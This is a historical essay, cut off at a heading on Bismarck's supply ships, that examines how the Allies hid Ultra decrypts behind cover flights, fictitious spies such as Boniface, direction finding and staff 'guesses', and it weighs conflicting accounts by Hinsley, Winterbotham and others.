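Accounts disagree on whether the flight that found the Duisburg convoy was planned as cover. Defense Media Network reports that the intelligence went to Malta and that the Maryland then found the convoy, but gives no reason for the flight. *November 9, 1941* (2019), a post on the popular history blog World War Two Daily, says that the RAF sent Adrian Warburton, a celebrated reconnaissance pilot, over Naples to confirm that the convoy was there, and that the British then credited him with finding it to avoid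 mentioning Ultra. Other writers call the flight fortuitous, which would mean that nobody planned it as cover.

The blog cites no source for its account of the motive, and it places the flight over Naples. An aircraft there could have shown that ships were loading, but not where Force K would find them at sea a day or more later. A sighting east of the toe of Italy on the afternoon of 8 November explains the interception much better. The two versions may describe different flights. Either way, the case for deliberate cover rests mainly on the decrypt having come before the sighting.

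That order would look the same if the Maryland had been on a routine patrol. British aircraft were already finding ships around southern Italy, so a sighting needed no special explanation. On the same day, 8 November, they sighted another convoy, bound from Brindisi to Benghazi, as it left the Adriatic.

Proof is scarce partly because the procedure was secret. If a crew did not know why headquarters had chosen its search area, the squadron's records would describe a cover flight and an ordinary patrol in the same words. The best evidence would be an order from an officer who received Ultra, sent after the decrypt arrived and directing an aircraft to the place named in the decrypt. Records from the highest level survive for some convoys. History Commons, a digital archive, describes a file in which the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, the First Sea Lord and Churchill exchanged notes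 about a large Italian convoy that might sail on 23 January under heavy escort. Such papers can establish who knew about a convoy, but a historian would still have to connect them to a particular aircraft.

Hinsley's statement that the British had to sight every ship before attacking it is good evidence that the rule existed. He was well placed to know, though he had worked at Bletchley rather than on the staff in Cairo or Malta, and he was speaking about fifty years later. His statement cannot prove that any particular flight was cover. If the well-known story that the British attacked a convoy from Naples without a sighting is true, they did not always follow the rule.

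### Four hundred submarines and three aeroplanes

The best-known claim about the success of cover flights comes from the same answer in 1993. Hinsley told his audience that, because of the sightings, the Germans and Italians assumed the British had 400 submarines when they had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta when they had three aeroplanes. Later writers often repeat these figures, sometimes saying instead that Malta had three aircraft "at times".

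Hinsley named no German or Italian document as his source. He had a chance to correct the figures, since the published transcript includes his comments and amendments. But he was answering a question from memory, and other numbers in the talk are unreliable. For example, he said that C-38 decrypts reached 2,000 a day at the height of the Mediterranean war. That is about 60,000 a month, fifteen times the peak he had given in his lecture the year before.

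The figure of 400 submarines is also hard to believe as a naval staff's estimate. The size of Britain's prewar submarine fleet was publicly known, and no shipyards could have expanded it quickly enough to put 400 boats in one sea. Perhaps Hinsley remembered an officer's exaggeration, or a count of reported sightings that included the same boats many times. The figure of three aeroplanes is more plausible if he meant specialised reconnaissance aircraft at a bad moment in the siege of Malta. He cannot have meant every aircraft that could find a ship, because Wellingtons also found them.

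If the Axis blamed each loss on a sighting, and the sightings kept coming, they had good reason to overestimate how many aircraft and submarines were looking for them. This reasoning does not depend on the numbers, but without the document behind it, the figure of 400 should not be used to measure how far they were deceived.

### How much of the shipping did Ultra sink?

Hinsley gave several figures for Axis losses on the way to North Africa. They measure different things, and those in the 1993 talk are higher than those in the 1992 lecture.

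| Period | Share lost | Where he gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during the British offensive of November 1941 | Rising from 20 to 50 per cent of ships that sailed | Hinsley, 1992 |
| Second half of August 1942 | 33 per cent of cargo, 41 per cent of fuel | Hinsley, 1992 |
| October 1942 | 45 per cent of cargo | Hinsley, 1992 |
| "Two or three stages in the war" | 40 to 60 per cent of ships | Hinsley, 1993 |
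| Just before Alamein, and "again just before Gazala" | 60 per cent of shipping | Hinsley, 1993 |

Figures for November 1941 alone are higher still, with nearly 70 per cent of the supplies sent to Libya and 92 per cent of the fuel lost. The percentages may be consistent, because sinking a few tankers could push the fuel figure far above the share of ships lost.

Hinsley probably misspoke about Gazala. In the talk, he described it as the time when Rommel was stopped, but Rommel won that battle in the early summer of 1942. In the months before it, according to the 1992 lecture, German air power had neutralised Malta and "cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts". Hinsley may have been thinking of the autumn of 1941.

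All these figures are shares of Axis shipping that the Allies sank, with or without Ultra's help. Measuring Ultra's own share would require knowing how many of the same ships the British would have found without it. O'Hara and Cernuschi object on this point. They studied the two months before the battle of Alam el Halfa, which ended on 2 September 1942, so their period includes the August losses in the table. In a summary of their article quoted in Chris Intel Corner's blog post *New article on ULTRA in the Med* (2013), they argue that Ultra was not always accurate or timely, and that Hinsley credited it with sinkings that had nothing to do with signals intelligence or that involved ships not carrying supplies to Africa.

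They also argue that Italian codebreaking often offset what the British gained. Besides the aircraft reports, the Italians could read some first-class ciphers from British warships and shore bases, though more slowly. Their naval headquarters in Rome almost immediately passed on what it learned, so a convoy could act on a warning in time.

Hinsley died in 1998 and could not reply, but he had already contradicted the last point in his 1993 talk, saying that the Italians had made very little progress against any important Allied cipher. This does not settle the matter, because O'Hara and Cernuschi argue that the British did not know about the Italian successes and that hardly anyone had learned of them since.

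Hinsley's more careful writing on the value of Ultra is closer to theirs than the talk suggests. In 1989 he reviewed *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy*, by Ralph Bennett, another Bletchley veteran, for the London Review of Books. Bennett held that Ultra was valuable only when commanders had enough force to use it. Hinsley thought the relationship was more complicated. A small amount of Ultra had been crucial in the summer of 1942, when the British in Egypt were weaker than Rommel, but a much larger supply had little influence on the second battle of Alamein that autumn, because by then the British were much stronger.

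The history of Malta supports Bennett on shipping. Decrypts led to sinkings only when the British had aircraft, submarines or cruisers within reach of the ships. Bletchley had read the C-38 since the end of June 1941, but Force K did not arrive until late October, shortly before the heaviest losses of that year. When the Germans neutralised the island over the winter, the British went on reading the messages but could do much less about them. The number of decrypts peaked in July 1942, yet Hinsley himself said that the replenishment of Malta made the renewed offensive in August possible.

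This does not show that Ultra added little. Knowing where to search helps a commander a great deal when he has only three search aircraft, and less when he has three hundred. The timing shows that the British needed forces at Malta, but not how well those forces would have done without Ultra to guide their searches.

Hinsley, however, seems to have given the attacks on shipping too much credit in one place. In the talk he said that Ultra had kept Rommel out of Egypt chiefly by destroying his supplies at sea, and that General Claude Auchinleck, the British commander, had concluded that Rommel would otherwise have got through. In the 1992 lecture he used Auchinleck's opinion to support a narrower point about how the army had used Ultra on the battlefield during the retreat of June 1942 and the fighting at Alamein in July. The later version fits the dates better, since Malta had not yet recovered.

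O'Hara and Cernuschi's criticism of Hinsley's August figures is therefore plausible, though it covers only two months and does not address the Duisburg convoy or Cape Bon, where the link between decrypt and sinking is much clearer. If they are right about the other sinkings, the Italians were losing many ships to patrols that had found them without help from decrypts, and each of those losses made the next cover flight easier to believe.

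## Which invented spies were given the credit?

In 1940 the British began to credit their Enigma intelligence to an invented spy, who became known as Boniface. He supposedly ran a network of agents, also fictitious, throughout Germany for the Secret Intelligence Service. A reconnaissance aircraft could explain how the British had found a convoy, but a pilot could not have seen much of what Bletchley read, such as a division's fuel stocks or a general's orders for the following week. A spy with access to German papers could have known such things.

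Hinsley thought the invented spy was an amateurish cover story. In his 1989 review of Bennett's book for the London Review of Books, he explained that decrypts had become available unexpectedly, and nobody had set up a way to let the people who needed them into the secret in time for the fighting in Norway and France. The British adopted the spy in haste because they could use him at once.

### How a decrypt became a spy's report

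Hut Three at Bletchley Park turned decrypts from the German army and air force into finished intelligence. Its staff worked around the clock in eight-hour watches, translating the messages, checking them and sorting them by urgency. While the agent disguise lasted, they also had to remove the signs that a report had begun as a radio message. Both of these texts are invented:

> Decrypt: To (address garbled). 14 transport aircraft with fuel land Derna 0900 hours 3 May. Fighter escort requested.

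> Report: Source saw a request for fighters to escort fourteen transport aircraft, which are to land at Derna with fuel at 0900 hours on 3 May. Source believes the request went to Air Corps X.

In this example, the staff have worked out the missing address by comparing the message with others. A spy would not have had a team of analysts who knew German radio habits, so the staff presented their deduction as the spy's opinion. In a real report, they might also write that "source" believed a document had come from Army Group G. People who worked at Bletchley sometimes found keeping up the pretence infantile. Churchill, who knew the truth and read Hut Three's reports every day, often objected to their prose style.

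A spy's report could keep exact times and places, unlike an order based on Ultra, because a spy who has read a document can quote it. This made the reports valuable but the spy hard to believe in. A real agent sees the papers in one or two offices and may need days to get word out, while "Source" apparently read the correspondence of headquarters all over Europe and could report within hours.

The British also labelled Ultra signals to look like spies' reports. Signals to General Archibald Wavell, the commander-in-chief in the Middle East, carried the prefix OL, for "Orange Leonard". According to the Churchill journal Finest Hour (2011), this was a typical prefix for messages from an individual spy, so anyone but Wavell who saw one would assume that an agent had supplied the information.

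Bennett thought the disguise had misled commanders as well. In his account, few of them learned the truth for some time, and generals who had been taught to distrust spies ignored the best intelligence they had. Hinsley disagreed, writing that after the fall of France the British gave everyone they indoctrinated a full explanation of the source, with a few possible exceptions such as General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defence of Crete in May 1941. He attributed Ultra's limited value in North Africa before 1942 to the shortage of German army decrypts.

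The OL prefix fits Hinsley's version, since it was meant to mislead people who were not supposed to read the signals. Bennett may still be right about 1940, when the British had no other way of protecting what they sent.

The disguise lasted longest in the large Whitehall departments, where sections cleared to know about Ultra worked beside sections that knew nothing of it. The Admiralty never used the disguise and protected its decrypts by other means.

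### Tiltman's three kinds of reader

Brigadier Tiltman told USCIB that three groups of officials received the supposed agents' reports. The first group knew what the reports really were and used them properly.

Nobody had told the second group, but they guessed correctly. They sometimes used the intelligence improperly, and the Government Code and Cypher School could not stop them because it had no control over them. Unlike indoctrinated officers, who had signed a special oath and had to follow rules about what they could repeat, these officials had promised nothing, and nobody could warn them to be careful without confirming their guess.

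The third group believed the story. Tiltman called them "entirely unimaginative" and said they threw the reports away as the worthless work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

If Tiltman was right, the invented spies best fooled the people who then made no use of the intelligence. The officials most likely to see its value were also the most likely to notice that no spy could have supplied it. Cover flights avoided this problem because officers trusted reconnaissance and would act on a sighting without knowing what had prompted the flight.

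His account is probably too simple. Some officials must have believed in the spy and used his reports anyway, or the British would have had little reason to keep him for so long. People in Hut Three also worried less about readers who guessed, because they supposed that a shrewd reader might connect "source" with codes and ciphers but could work out nothing more. This was reassuring only if the reader kept his guess to himself, because a German who heard it would not have needed to know more.

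### Why the British dropped the disguise

By the end of 1943 the British had stopped disguising Ultra in this way. USCIB attributes the change only to "political reasons" irrelevant to its subject, and adds that the disguise had apparently not been unsatisfactory as cover. That verdict is generous given Tiltman's three groups, which appear directly above it.

The politics may have concerned who got the credit. The directors of intelligence in the army, navy and air force twice tried to take control of Ultra from Menzies, according to Coldspur's *Sonia's Radio*, a series of blog posts on wartime espionage. They are unlikely to have liked a convention that credited Menzies's spies with the codebreakers' work. The 1943 agreement with the Americans may also have mattered, because it brought in many new recipients under common rules. Both explanations are guesses. By then the disguise was also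 less necessary, since indoctrination had left fewer readers to deceive.

Staffs could still pass on a particular item as an agent's report, real or "manufactured", which was one of the five official methods. The name Boniface also survived, largely because Churchill liked it. According to Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, Churchill expected an enemy who came across the name to assume that he was relying on a super agent. Hinsley noted that the name appeared in Churchill's letters and telegrams until the end of the war.

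The catalogue of the prime minister's intelligence papers supports this. It lists The National Archives' *BONIFACE reports* (1945), a file dated 29 April, and an entry titled *BONIFACE, see 9124* (1945), dated 7 May, the day Germany signed its surrender at Reims. By then the name was a label for papers whose origin Churchill had always known, though it could still have misled a German who intercepted one of his telegrams.

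### The "trusted agent" in the warning to Stalin

Churchill also used an invented agent to warn Stalin that Germany might attack the Soviet Union. In late March 1941, decrypts showed the Germans starting to move armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland as soon as they thought Yugoslavia had joined their side. When a coup in Belgrade overturned that arrangement, they cancelled the move. Churchill concluded that Hitler had planned to attack Russia once the Balkans were under control, and had postponed the attack to deal with Yugoslavia first.

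On 3 April Churchill wrote a short message telling Stalin that a "trusted agent" had reported the movement of three of the five armoured divisions in Romania, and its cancellation. He left Stalin to work out the significance. Sir Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador in Moscow, feared that so brief a message would weaken the fuller warnings he had already given. He did not hand it over until 19 April, and then to a deputy foreign minister.

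Attributing Churchill's warning to a spy hid from Stalin the best reason to believe it. Churchill knew of the German move from the Germans' own signals, but Stalin had only the word of an unnamed British agent, passed on by a government that badly wanted Russia in the war. The truth probably would not have persuaded him, since he also dismissed warnings from his own spies. Churchill could not safely have told him in any case, because the Soviet Union still had a pact with Germany. If Moscow had mentioned the decrypts to Berlin, Britain could have lost its ability to read Enigma.

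USCIB describes a later warning, in June 1941, which the British and Americans agreed to give Moscow based on Japanese diplomatic decrypts. This account rests on the writer's memory alone, because he found no trace of the warning in the records he examined.

### Was the "Lucy" ring a British channel?

After the invasion, Britain sent its summaries to the Russians through its military mission in Moscow. The British removed critical details, such as the identities of German units, and the mission asked the Russians never to mention by radio that Britain was giving them intelligence. According to Coldspur's summary of the official history, Hinsley wrote that this worked quite well until the summer of 1942. The British then grew tired of getting little in return, and the telegrams containing high-grade signals intelligence "dwindled to a trickle".

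Several writers have claimed that Britain also secretly passed Ultra to Moscow through a Soviet spy ring, disguising it as the work of traitors in the German high command. The ring received remarkably good information about the German army from Rudolf Roessler, code-named "Lucy", a German émigré in Switzerland. These writers claim that much of this information was Ultra, and that Alexander Foote, an English radio operator in the ring, was really working for the Secret Intelligence Service.

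The journalist Malcolm Muggeridge, who had served in the Secret Intelligence Service during the war, made the claim first. Coldspur follows it through three versions:

| Year | What Muggeridge wrote |
|---|---|
| 1967 | The British could have used the ring in this way. When he put the idea to Foote, Foote "looked faintly startled and then abruptly changed the subject". Three weeks later Muggeridge conceded that it was "only a suggestion". |
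| 1968 | The Russians did get all the relevant Bletchley material through Lucy. |
| 1973 | Foote himself had told him so. |

Foote had reportedly died more than ten years before the first version appeared, so he could not correct any version. It is hard to see why Muggeridge would have left out a confession in 1967 and described a change of subject instead, unless he was protecting himself or a man already dead. A friend of Foote's also wrote to the newspaper in 1967, saying Foote had repeatedly told her he did not know the source of Lucy's information, except that it came straight from the German high command.

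Later books added detail, but readers could check little of it. Richard Deacon argued in 1969 that the reports had arrived too regularly to be the work of spies in Germany. In 1975 Charles Whiting wrote that Menzies and Winterbotham had arranged the channel because the official one was not working. Anthony Read and David Fisher devoted a book to the theory, *Operation Lucy*, in 1980. They thanked an impressive list of wartime officials, but the only sources they gave were things they said some of those officials had told them in confidence.

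Deacon's argument is the most interesting, because a careful reader in Whitehall might have raised the same objection to Boniface, that reports so regular and well informed do not look like espionage. But Moscow also sent Lucy detailed questions and received answers, which Ultra cannot easily explain. Bletchley could read only what the Germans happened to send by radio, so it could not reliably answer questions on demand. R. A. Haldane, a former intelligence officer, made this point in 1978 and concluded that whatever Britain gave the Russians, it gave them directly.

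A channel through Switzerland would also have been risky, because German codebreakers were working on the ring's own messages. Supporters of the theory can reply that a German who read those messages would have looked for traitors in Berlin and left the ciphers alone. Churchill hoped that an enemy who came across Boniface would do the same. This explains how the channel could have worked, but it is not evidence that the channel existed.

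Hinsley dismissed the idea in one sentence of the official history, which begins "There is no truth in the much-publicised claim". Coldspur finds this far too curt, and suspects that officers with grievances against Menzies had told the truth to the writers who made the claim. But grievances can also lead people to exaggerate, and none of these writers produced a British signal that passed a decrypt to Foote. Hinsley had access to the intelligence records, so his denial deserves more weight than what anonymous officers said in private, although it would be more persuasive if he had given his reasons.

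The legend may have grown out of the real cover story that Britain gave Moscow, which involved senior German officers and Switzerland. Muggeridge said in 1968 that the Lucy material reached Moscow in almost the same disguise, as the work of dissident German staff officers. Someone who half remembered the cover story could easily have attached it to the real spy ring. Deutsch pointed out that many historians before 1974 had similarly relied on stories invented to protect Ultra, without knowing it.

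### The ships from Naples

In the best-known story about an invented spy, five ships leave Naples with supplies that Rommel urgently needs. The British know from Ultra where the ships are going, but have no time to arrange a sighting as cover. They ask Churchill, who approves an attack, and all five ships are sunk. The Germans suspect a leak, so the British radio a message for the Germans to intercept, congratulating a nonexistent spy in Naples on his information. The Germans read it and blame the spy.

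The story probably first appeared in print in Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* (1974). Later versions give different reasons for the lack of a sighting. In some, time was short, and in others, fog covered the ships, so the Germans knew that no aircraft could have seen them. Some writers add that the message raised the spy's pay.

Fog explains the lack of an aircraft sighting better than haste does. The *Duisburg* convoy, which also sailed from Naples, was still at sea more than a day after the departure date given in the decrypts. If officers in the Mediterranean had time to refer a decision to London and wait for Churchill's reply, they probably had time to send an aircraft from Malta. Fog would have ruled out a believable sighting however long they had, though it would also have made it difficult to sink all five ships.

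Churchill's part in the story is plausible. He followed this traffic closely, and in September 1941 he complained to Menzies and the heads of the army and navy about a summary of decrypts on German fuel ships sailing between Naples and Bardia, in Libya. "Surely this is a dangerously large circulation," he wrote, in a minute that Gilbert quotes. The minute shows that he worried about who was reading such decrypts, but it does not mention a spy or an attack made without a sighting.

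The reliability of the rest depends largely on Winterbotham, who wrote mostly from memory. Louis Tordella, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, reviewed Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* and called it "a prolific source of misinformation". For example, Winterbotham wrongly thought that the Japanese navy had used Enigma. He also described a single decryption device, when the British alone had almost two hundred Bombes by 1944.

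Tordella also disliked the book because he thought nobody should have published it. But most of the mistakes he listed concern codebreaking, which Winterbotham had never done. Winterbotham had organised the Special Liaison Units and protected Ultra on its way to commanders, and Tordella gave him full credit for that. A message to a fictitious agent belongs to the part of the subject Winterbotham knew best, so he could well have heard of such a trick, or suggested one, and still have misremembered the convoy.

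The text of the message, a German copy of it, or an order to hunt for a spy in Naples would be good evidence for the story, but the usual tellings offer none of these. Bletchley read some of the German secret service's own signals, so a successful trick could also have left a trace in British files. The tellings also leave out the date and the ship's name, which would let a historian check the losses against Italian records. The *Duisburg* convoy resembles the one in the story, but a British aircraft had sighted it. An attack without a sighting would also have broken the rule that Hinsley described.

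The trick is believable, because it would have required one radio message and some Axis officers already blamed their losses on Italian traitors. The evidence that the British used it after sinking five particular ships is anecdotal. The claim that the Germans read and believed the message is even weaker, because only German records or British decrypts of German signals could confirm it.

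## How was Ultra passed off as direction finding, traffic study or staff judgement?

An invented spy had to be better informed than any real one could be, and shrewd readers noticed. Allied staffs could avoid this by crediting Ultra intelligence to a real but weaker source, such as direction finding (D/F) or the study of enemy radio traffic. Such a source already had its own stations, personnel and record of success, so the staffs only had to exaggerate what it had found on a particular day.

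### U-boat positions in the Atlantic

In the Atlantic, US Navy commanders at sea never received Ultra as such, according to USCIB. They received estimates of U-boat positions, ostensibly worked out from D/F fixes. Kenneth Knowles, who tracked U-boats in Washington for the commander-in-chief of the US fleet, handled Ultra with only two other people, his deputy and an enlisted man. They kept it in a small locked room beside the Atlantic intelligence centre. Knowles described the arrangement in 1977 in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, a set of papers by Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, and called D/F fixes and sightings "convenient cover".

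To fix a U-boat's position, shore stations measured the direction its signal came from. A plotter drew these bearings as lines on a chart, and they crossed somewhere near the boat. If a bearing was off by three degrees, its line would miss a boat 1,000 miles away by about 50 miles.

More direction-finding stations gave better fixes. According to *Ultra in the Atlantic* (Bray, 1994), the US Navy had 20 stations around the world in December 1941. Knowles recalled 30 to 35 reporting on the Atlantic later in the war, from South Africa to Iceland and across to Brazil. He normally had a rough fix from three to five bearings within half an hour of a U-boat's transmission, and a better one from eight to twelve within the hour. The staff graded each fix for accuracy. Only about 15 to 20 per cent earned the best grade, "within 50 miles", which still left nearly 8,000 square miles of sea to search.

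The ten months of 1942 when Bletchley could not read the Atlantic U-boats' signals showed how much D/F could do without decrypts. *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-Boats in World War II* (Russell, 1980) found that a fix often covered far too large an area to be much use, except to confirm that U-boats were on the convoy routes, which everybody knew. The German historian Jürgen Rohwer, in Beesly and colleagues, calculated that U-boats found 4 per cent of North Atlantic convoys in the summer of 1941, when Bletchley was reading their signals with little delay, and 34 per cent in the second half of 1942. Only a few more boats were on the routes in the later period, but German codebreakers were also reading more of the Allies' convoy signals by then.

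D/F worked much better once a U-boat had found a convoy. On 15 October 1941 *U-553* ran into convoy SC 48 by chance, torpedoed two ships and began sending hourly reports to bring up other boats. Allied stations did not need to decipher these reports, because a prefix marked them as a U-boat's contact signals and the bearings matched the position of a convoy that the Admiralty was already tracking. The Admiralty sent two corvettes and two destroyers to help the same afternoon, but the convoy still lost nine ships. A year later, more escorts carried their own D/F sets, and most of the convoys that U-boats found but did not attack in strength had used D/F to shake off the boats shadowing them.

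The cover story was believable because sailors had seen direction finding work. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, also made them report constantly by radio, so there was nearly always a recent signal that could explain a position. A destroyer captain received the estimate without the bearings behind it, so he could not tell how many stations had heard the boat. He might have wondered why some estimates were so good, but positions taken from decrypts could also be many miles out, because the U-boats' own navigation was often poor.

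D/F also helped establish these positions. The Germans disguised map references inside their messages, so a decrypt did not necessarily show where a boat was. The US Navy's codebreakers compared decrypts with D/F fixes to work out the references and, as Bray shows, added the fix when they typed up the translation. The navy also compared recordings of how individual U-boat operators sent Morse, a technique it called TINA. TINA gave Knowles a second explanation for knowing which boat was where.

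The use of decrypted orders to a U-boat was harder to cover. If Dönitz told a silent boat to be at a certain place in two days, a bearing could not explain how the Americans knew where to find it. Knowles said that his office never used Ultra to direct an attack without a supporting fix or sighting, though on one occasion that evidence was very weak. The Americans were more willing than the British to attack on this intelligence, so they needed the cover more often.

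By the end of the war the Germans were introducing equipment that could send a whole message in perhaps ten seconds. Knowles feared this would wreck the direction-finding system and make interception much harder. It would also have weakened the cover story, since the navy could hardly credit a fix to stations that had no time to take a bearing.

USCIB records that people in the US Navy generally attributed its success against the U-boats to excellent direction finding. The Germans also credited Allied locating devices. Both beliefs were partly true, and the navy had no reason to correct its own sailors.

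### Slang for the submarines

Messages to American submarines in the Pacific needed a different disguise, because the submarines were hunting convoys that might not reach the decrypted position for days. According to USCIB, the captains received specific information, carefully reworded and sent in secure ciphers. The senders often added American slang to avoid suspicion about the source. Only one or two officers aboard each submarine could see the messages.

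USCIB gives no example, so this one is invented:

> Decrypt: Convoy of four tankers will pass 10 miles east of Cape Tamori at 1200 hours on 9 March.

> Message to submarine: Four fat boys strolling past Tamori on the ninth, ten miles out to the east. Be there for lunch.

A literal translation is as stiff as a Japanese staff message, and anyone comparing the two would see where it came from. The second message sounds like a tip from one American to another, but it keeps the place, date and hour because the submarine could not intercept the convoy without them. The slang could hide that the message was translated from Japanese, though it left unexplained how headquarters knew the tankers' route.

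The submarine force relied mainly on ciphers to protect this intelligence. According to a navy memorandum reproduced in Station HYPO's *17 June 1947*, the force's operations officer had access to all the communications intelligence files and a private telephone line to the intelligence centre at Pearl Harbor. He relayed convoy routes in special internal codes that only submarines carried. American surface ships might be able to decipher the outer message, but they could not tell what kind of information was inside.

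### Choosing the right reading in Europe

In the European campaign, staff officers often published Ultra as their own deduction from Y, the radio traffic intercepted in the field. Y could show that German aircraft were active in an area but not what they were doing. The intercepts were often fragmentary and allowed more than one conclusion. An officer who had read Ultra knew which conclusion was right and could present it as an intelligent guess.

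The best descriptions come from the American officers who handled Ultra at field headquarters. After the German surrender, they wrote informal reports for an Anglo-American team evaluating Ultra for future use, according to the catalogue entry for The National Archives' *ULTRA* (1945). They had some reason to stress the value of their own work, but little reason to invent these methods, which several described independently.

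USCIB quotes an example from the officer at the US Ninth Air Force. Soon after German jets began to fly on the Western Front, the Y staff noticed that whenever jets were up, ordinary fighters were also up, well behind the front. The Y staff did not know why. The fighters might have been training, or waiting for Allied bombers. Ultra indicated that they were guarding the jets' airfields during take-off and landing. The Y staff could then publish the "guess" that the fighters were screening the airfields, and support it with their own observation that the two kinds of aircraft always flew at the same times.

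An intelligent officer could have reached that conclusion without Ultra, but he would have been less sure of it and might have kept it to himself until he had more evidence.

In January 1945 the Germans withdrew a large proportion of their fighter units from the west to meet the Russian offensive. Y provided most of the information about the withdrawal. Traffic study showed that the force had shrunk and which groups of airfields had gone quiet. Since the Y staff knew which units had used those airfields, they could work out fairly precisely which had left. The Ninth Air Force officer thought a good estimate was possible from Y alone, but that Ultra let the staff state it with more assurance and precision. They no longer had to allow for the possibility that a unit was still there and keeping radio silence.

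When Ultra showed that a unit had moved, the staff searched Y for signs of the move so that they could report it openly. They also checked Ultra for confirmation or details when Y suggested a move.

Sometimes the open evidence supported much less of what the staff published. Where several airfields lay close together, direction finding could seldom show which one a signal had come from. Ultra identified the airfield, and the staff made what the officer called another accurate "guess". The bearing was genuine, but nothing in the Y evidence favoured one airfield over its neighbours.

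### Removing mistakes

Ultra also helped keep errors out of ordinary intelligence. The postwar army study held by NSA, the US National Security Agency, called it "the guide and the censor" of conclusions from other sources. Ultra officers read the summaries drafted for lower headquarters by colleagues who did not know about Ultra, and changed or removed passages they knew to be wrong. This was easier than adding new facts, because they did not have to cite a source for removing a mistake.

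One Ultra officer wrote notes on the enemy using everything from other sources that he knew to be correct, and filled the gaps with Ultra presented as speculation or reasoning. His army served for a time under the British, and he found their informal notes better for this than the reports prescribed in American manuals.

An Ultra officer still had to explain to his colleagues why he was so well informed. The officer at the Ninth Tactical Air Command posed as a self-appointed expert on the German air force. He received all the ordinary reports on the subject and used them to write articles for the daily intelligence summary, so his colleagues had no reason to wonder why he knew so much about airfields.

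In another case at the same command, Ultra prevented a mistake and led to better evidence. During the Normandy campaign, a captured German pilot told his interrogators that his unit was based near a town called Essay. The intelligence officer of an American air wing, who did not receive Ultra, knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay at once. The Ultra officer at the command's headquarters remembered a message that placed German fighters at Essay and Lonrai. He also remembered other Ultra intelligence that the Germans had ploughed up the airfield at Lessay.

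The headquarters advised the wing not to bomb Lessay and sent an aircraft to photograph the area the pilot had described. The photographs showed airstrips at Essay and Lonrai, and a third at Barville, which had not yet appeared in Ultra. American aircraft attacked all three the next day. Ultra had kept the officers from misreading the prisoner's statement, but that statement was reason enough to take the photographs, and the photographs were reason enough to attack.

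### One of five divisions

Allied Force Headquarters in the Mediterranean had another way of handling an exact fact from Ultra. Suppose it knew that a particular German division was moving up to face the American Fifth Army or the British Eighth Army. An American officer who visited the theatre, and whose report USCIB reproduces, described three things the headquarters might write, depending on what other evidence it had:

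1. Air photographs suggested such a move.
2. A prisoner had placed the division in an area from which it might be moving to the front.
3. The Germans had lost so many men in that sector that reinforcement was likely, and any of five available divisions might come.

The last version needed no photograph or prisoner as a cover source. The casualties were known, the five divisions were available, and a commander short of men might well send for one of them. The headquarters knew from Ultra which division had received the order, and included it among the five.

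This hid more than the Ninth Air Force's guesses did. Readers learned the more urgent point, that a fresh division was probably coming, but they had to allow for five possible divisions when the headquarters knew which one it was. The visitor wrote that readers could be told the name once less secret evidence confirmed it.

He insisted that if the headquarters cited a photograph or a prisoner, the evidence had to be genuine. A staff could invent agents' reports, probably because a spy's identity was secret anyway and few people could check whether he existed. But photographs and prisoners passed through many hands. A corps intelligence officer might ask for a print of the photograph or want the prisoner questioned again, and a staff that had invented either would have to invent more to support it.

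The requirement also meant that Ultra officers had to know the ordinary sources well. Officers throughout the Mediterranean told American visitors that a newcomer without experience of ordinary intelligence would be no use with Ultra. One visitor's report describes the job as building the ordinary picture until it matched the secret one. To do that, an officer had to know which photograph might show a move and which prisoner might have heard of it.

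### The French First Army

The Ultra officer at Sixth Army Group seldom had to make up a cover story for the French First Army, because few of the decrypts that concerned that army were urgent. The French usually benefited from Ultra indirectly, through the army group's estimates of enemy strength. American officers who had read Ultra wrote these estimates, which looked to the French like ordinary intelligence, though better than their own.

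French liaison officers also worked inside the army group's headquarters. They did not attend its staff conferences, so they missed most of the discussion, but one or two in the intelligence section could see the locked room and the generals who visited it every day. The Ultra officer suspected that one of them, Major de Chiselle, had largely guessed what was going on, but thought him "too much of a gentleman" to ask.

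The air force that supported the two armies had a harder problem, because its American commander wanted French and American officers to work together in one staff, and the deputy head of intelligence was French. The Americans therefore kept Ultra out of the building. They told only the commander, his deputy and the head of intelligence about it, and these three went to the army group each morning for a briefing. If something urgent came in later, an Ultra officer walked over and told one of them in person. The Ultra officer thought the rest of the staff probably speculated little about the morning conference, because the army group did many things they did not expect to know about.

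USCIB concluded that the French were not particularly handicapped, but that is an American judgement. It was understandable that the French protested at the army group's low estimates of German strength if they were relying on the kind of evidence that the Americans had learned to ignore. NSA's study mentions agents' persistent reports of large German forces in and behind the Colmar pocket, the area of Alsace that French and American troops were trying to clear. Ultra contradicted these reports, but the Americans could not tell the French.

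Passing Ultra off as staff judgement worked well when genuine evidence supported the right conclusion but was too weak to establish it. Its weakness was that when most of the open evidence suggested the wrong conclusion, the staff could only ask others to trust them.

### Borrowed confidence

A cover story of this kind is hard to disprove because the evidence in it is real. Anyone who checked the Ninth Air Force's report on the jets would find that ordinary fighters had flown at the same times and that the reasoning was sensible. The story was false only in suggesting that this evidence had made the staff as sure as they sounded. Their confidence came from Ultra, and the Ninth Air Force officer admitted that, without it, many of their opinions would have been more hesitant or would "not have been risked at all".

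A long run of correct guesses is more suspicious than a single one, which could be chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a staff publishes 20 independent opinions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right on the open evidence. The staff should be wrong about eight times, and the chance of getting all 20 right is about one in 27,000.

A reader could notice this only by collecting the opinions, finding out later which were true, and judging how strong the evidence had been at the time. A German who captured one summary could do none of these things. Allied readers could do some of them, but they could assume the staff were just good at their job.

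People who could see Ultra could much more easily tell when other intelligence drew on it. The officer at the air force with the mixed staff noticed that Supreme Headquarters' widely circulated weekly list of German fuel and ammunition dumps was almost completely reliable and changed quickly in response to Ultra. His colleagues used the same list and never connected it with Ultra.

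## When was the cover thin, and what happened?

Some targets were so valuable that Allied commanders attacked them with a poor cover story or none. Several were in places the enemy thought were secret, such as a tanker's waiting position in an empty part of the ocean.

### The supply ships for *Bismarck*

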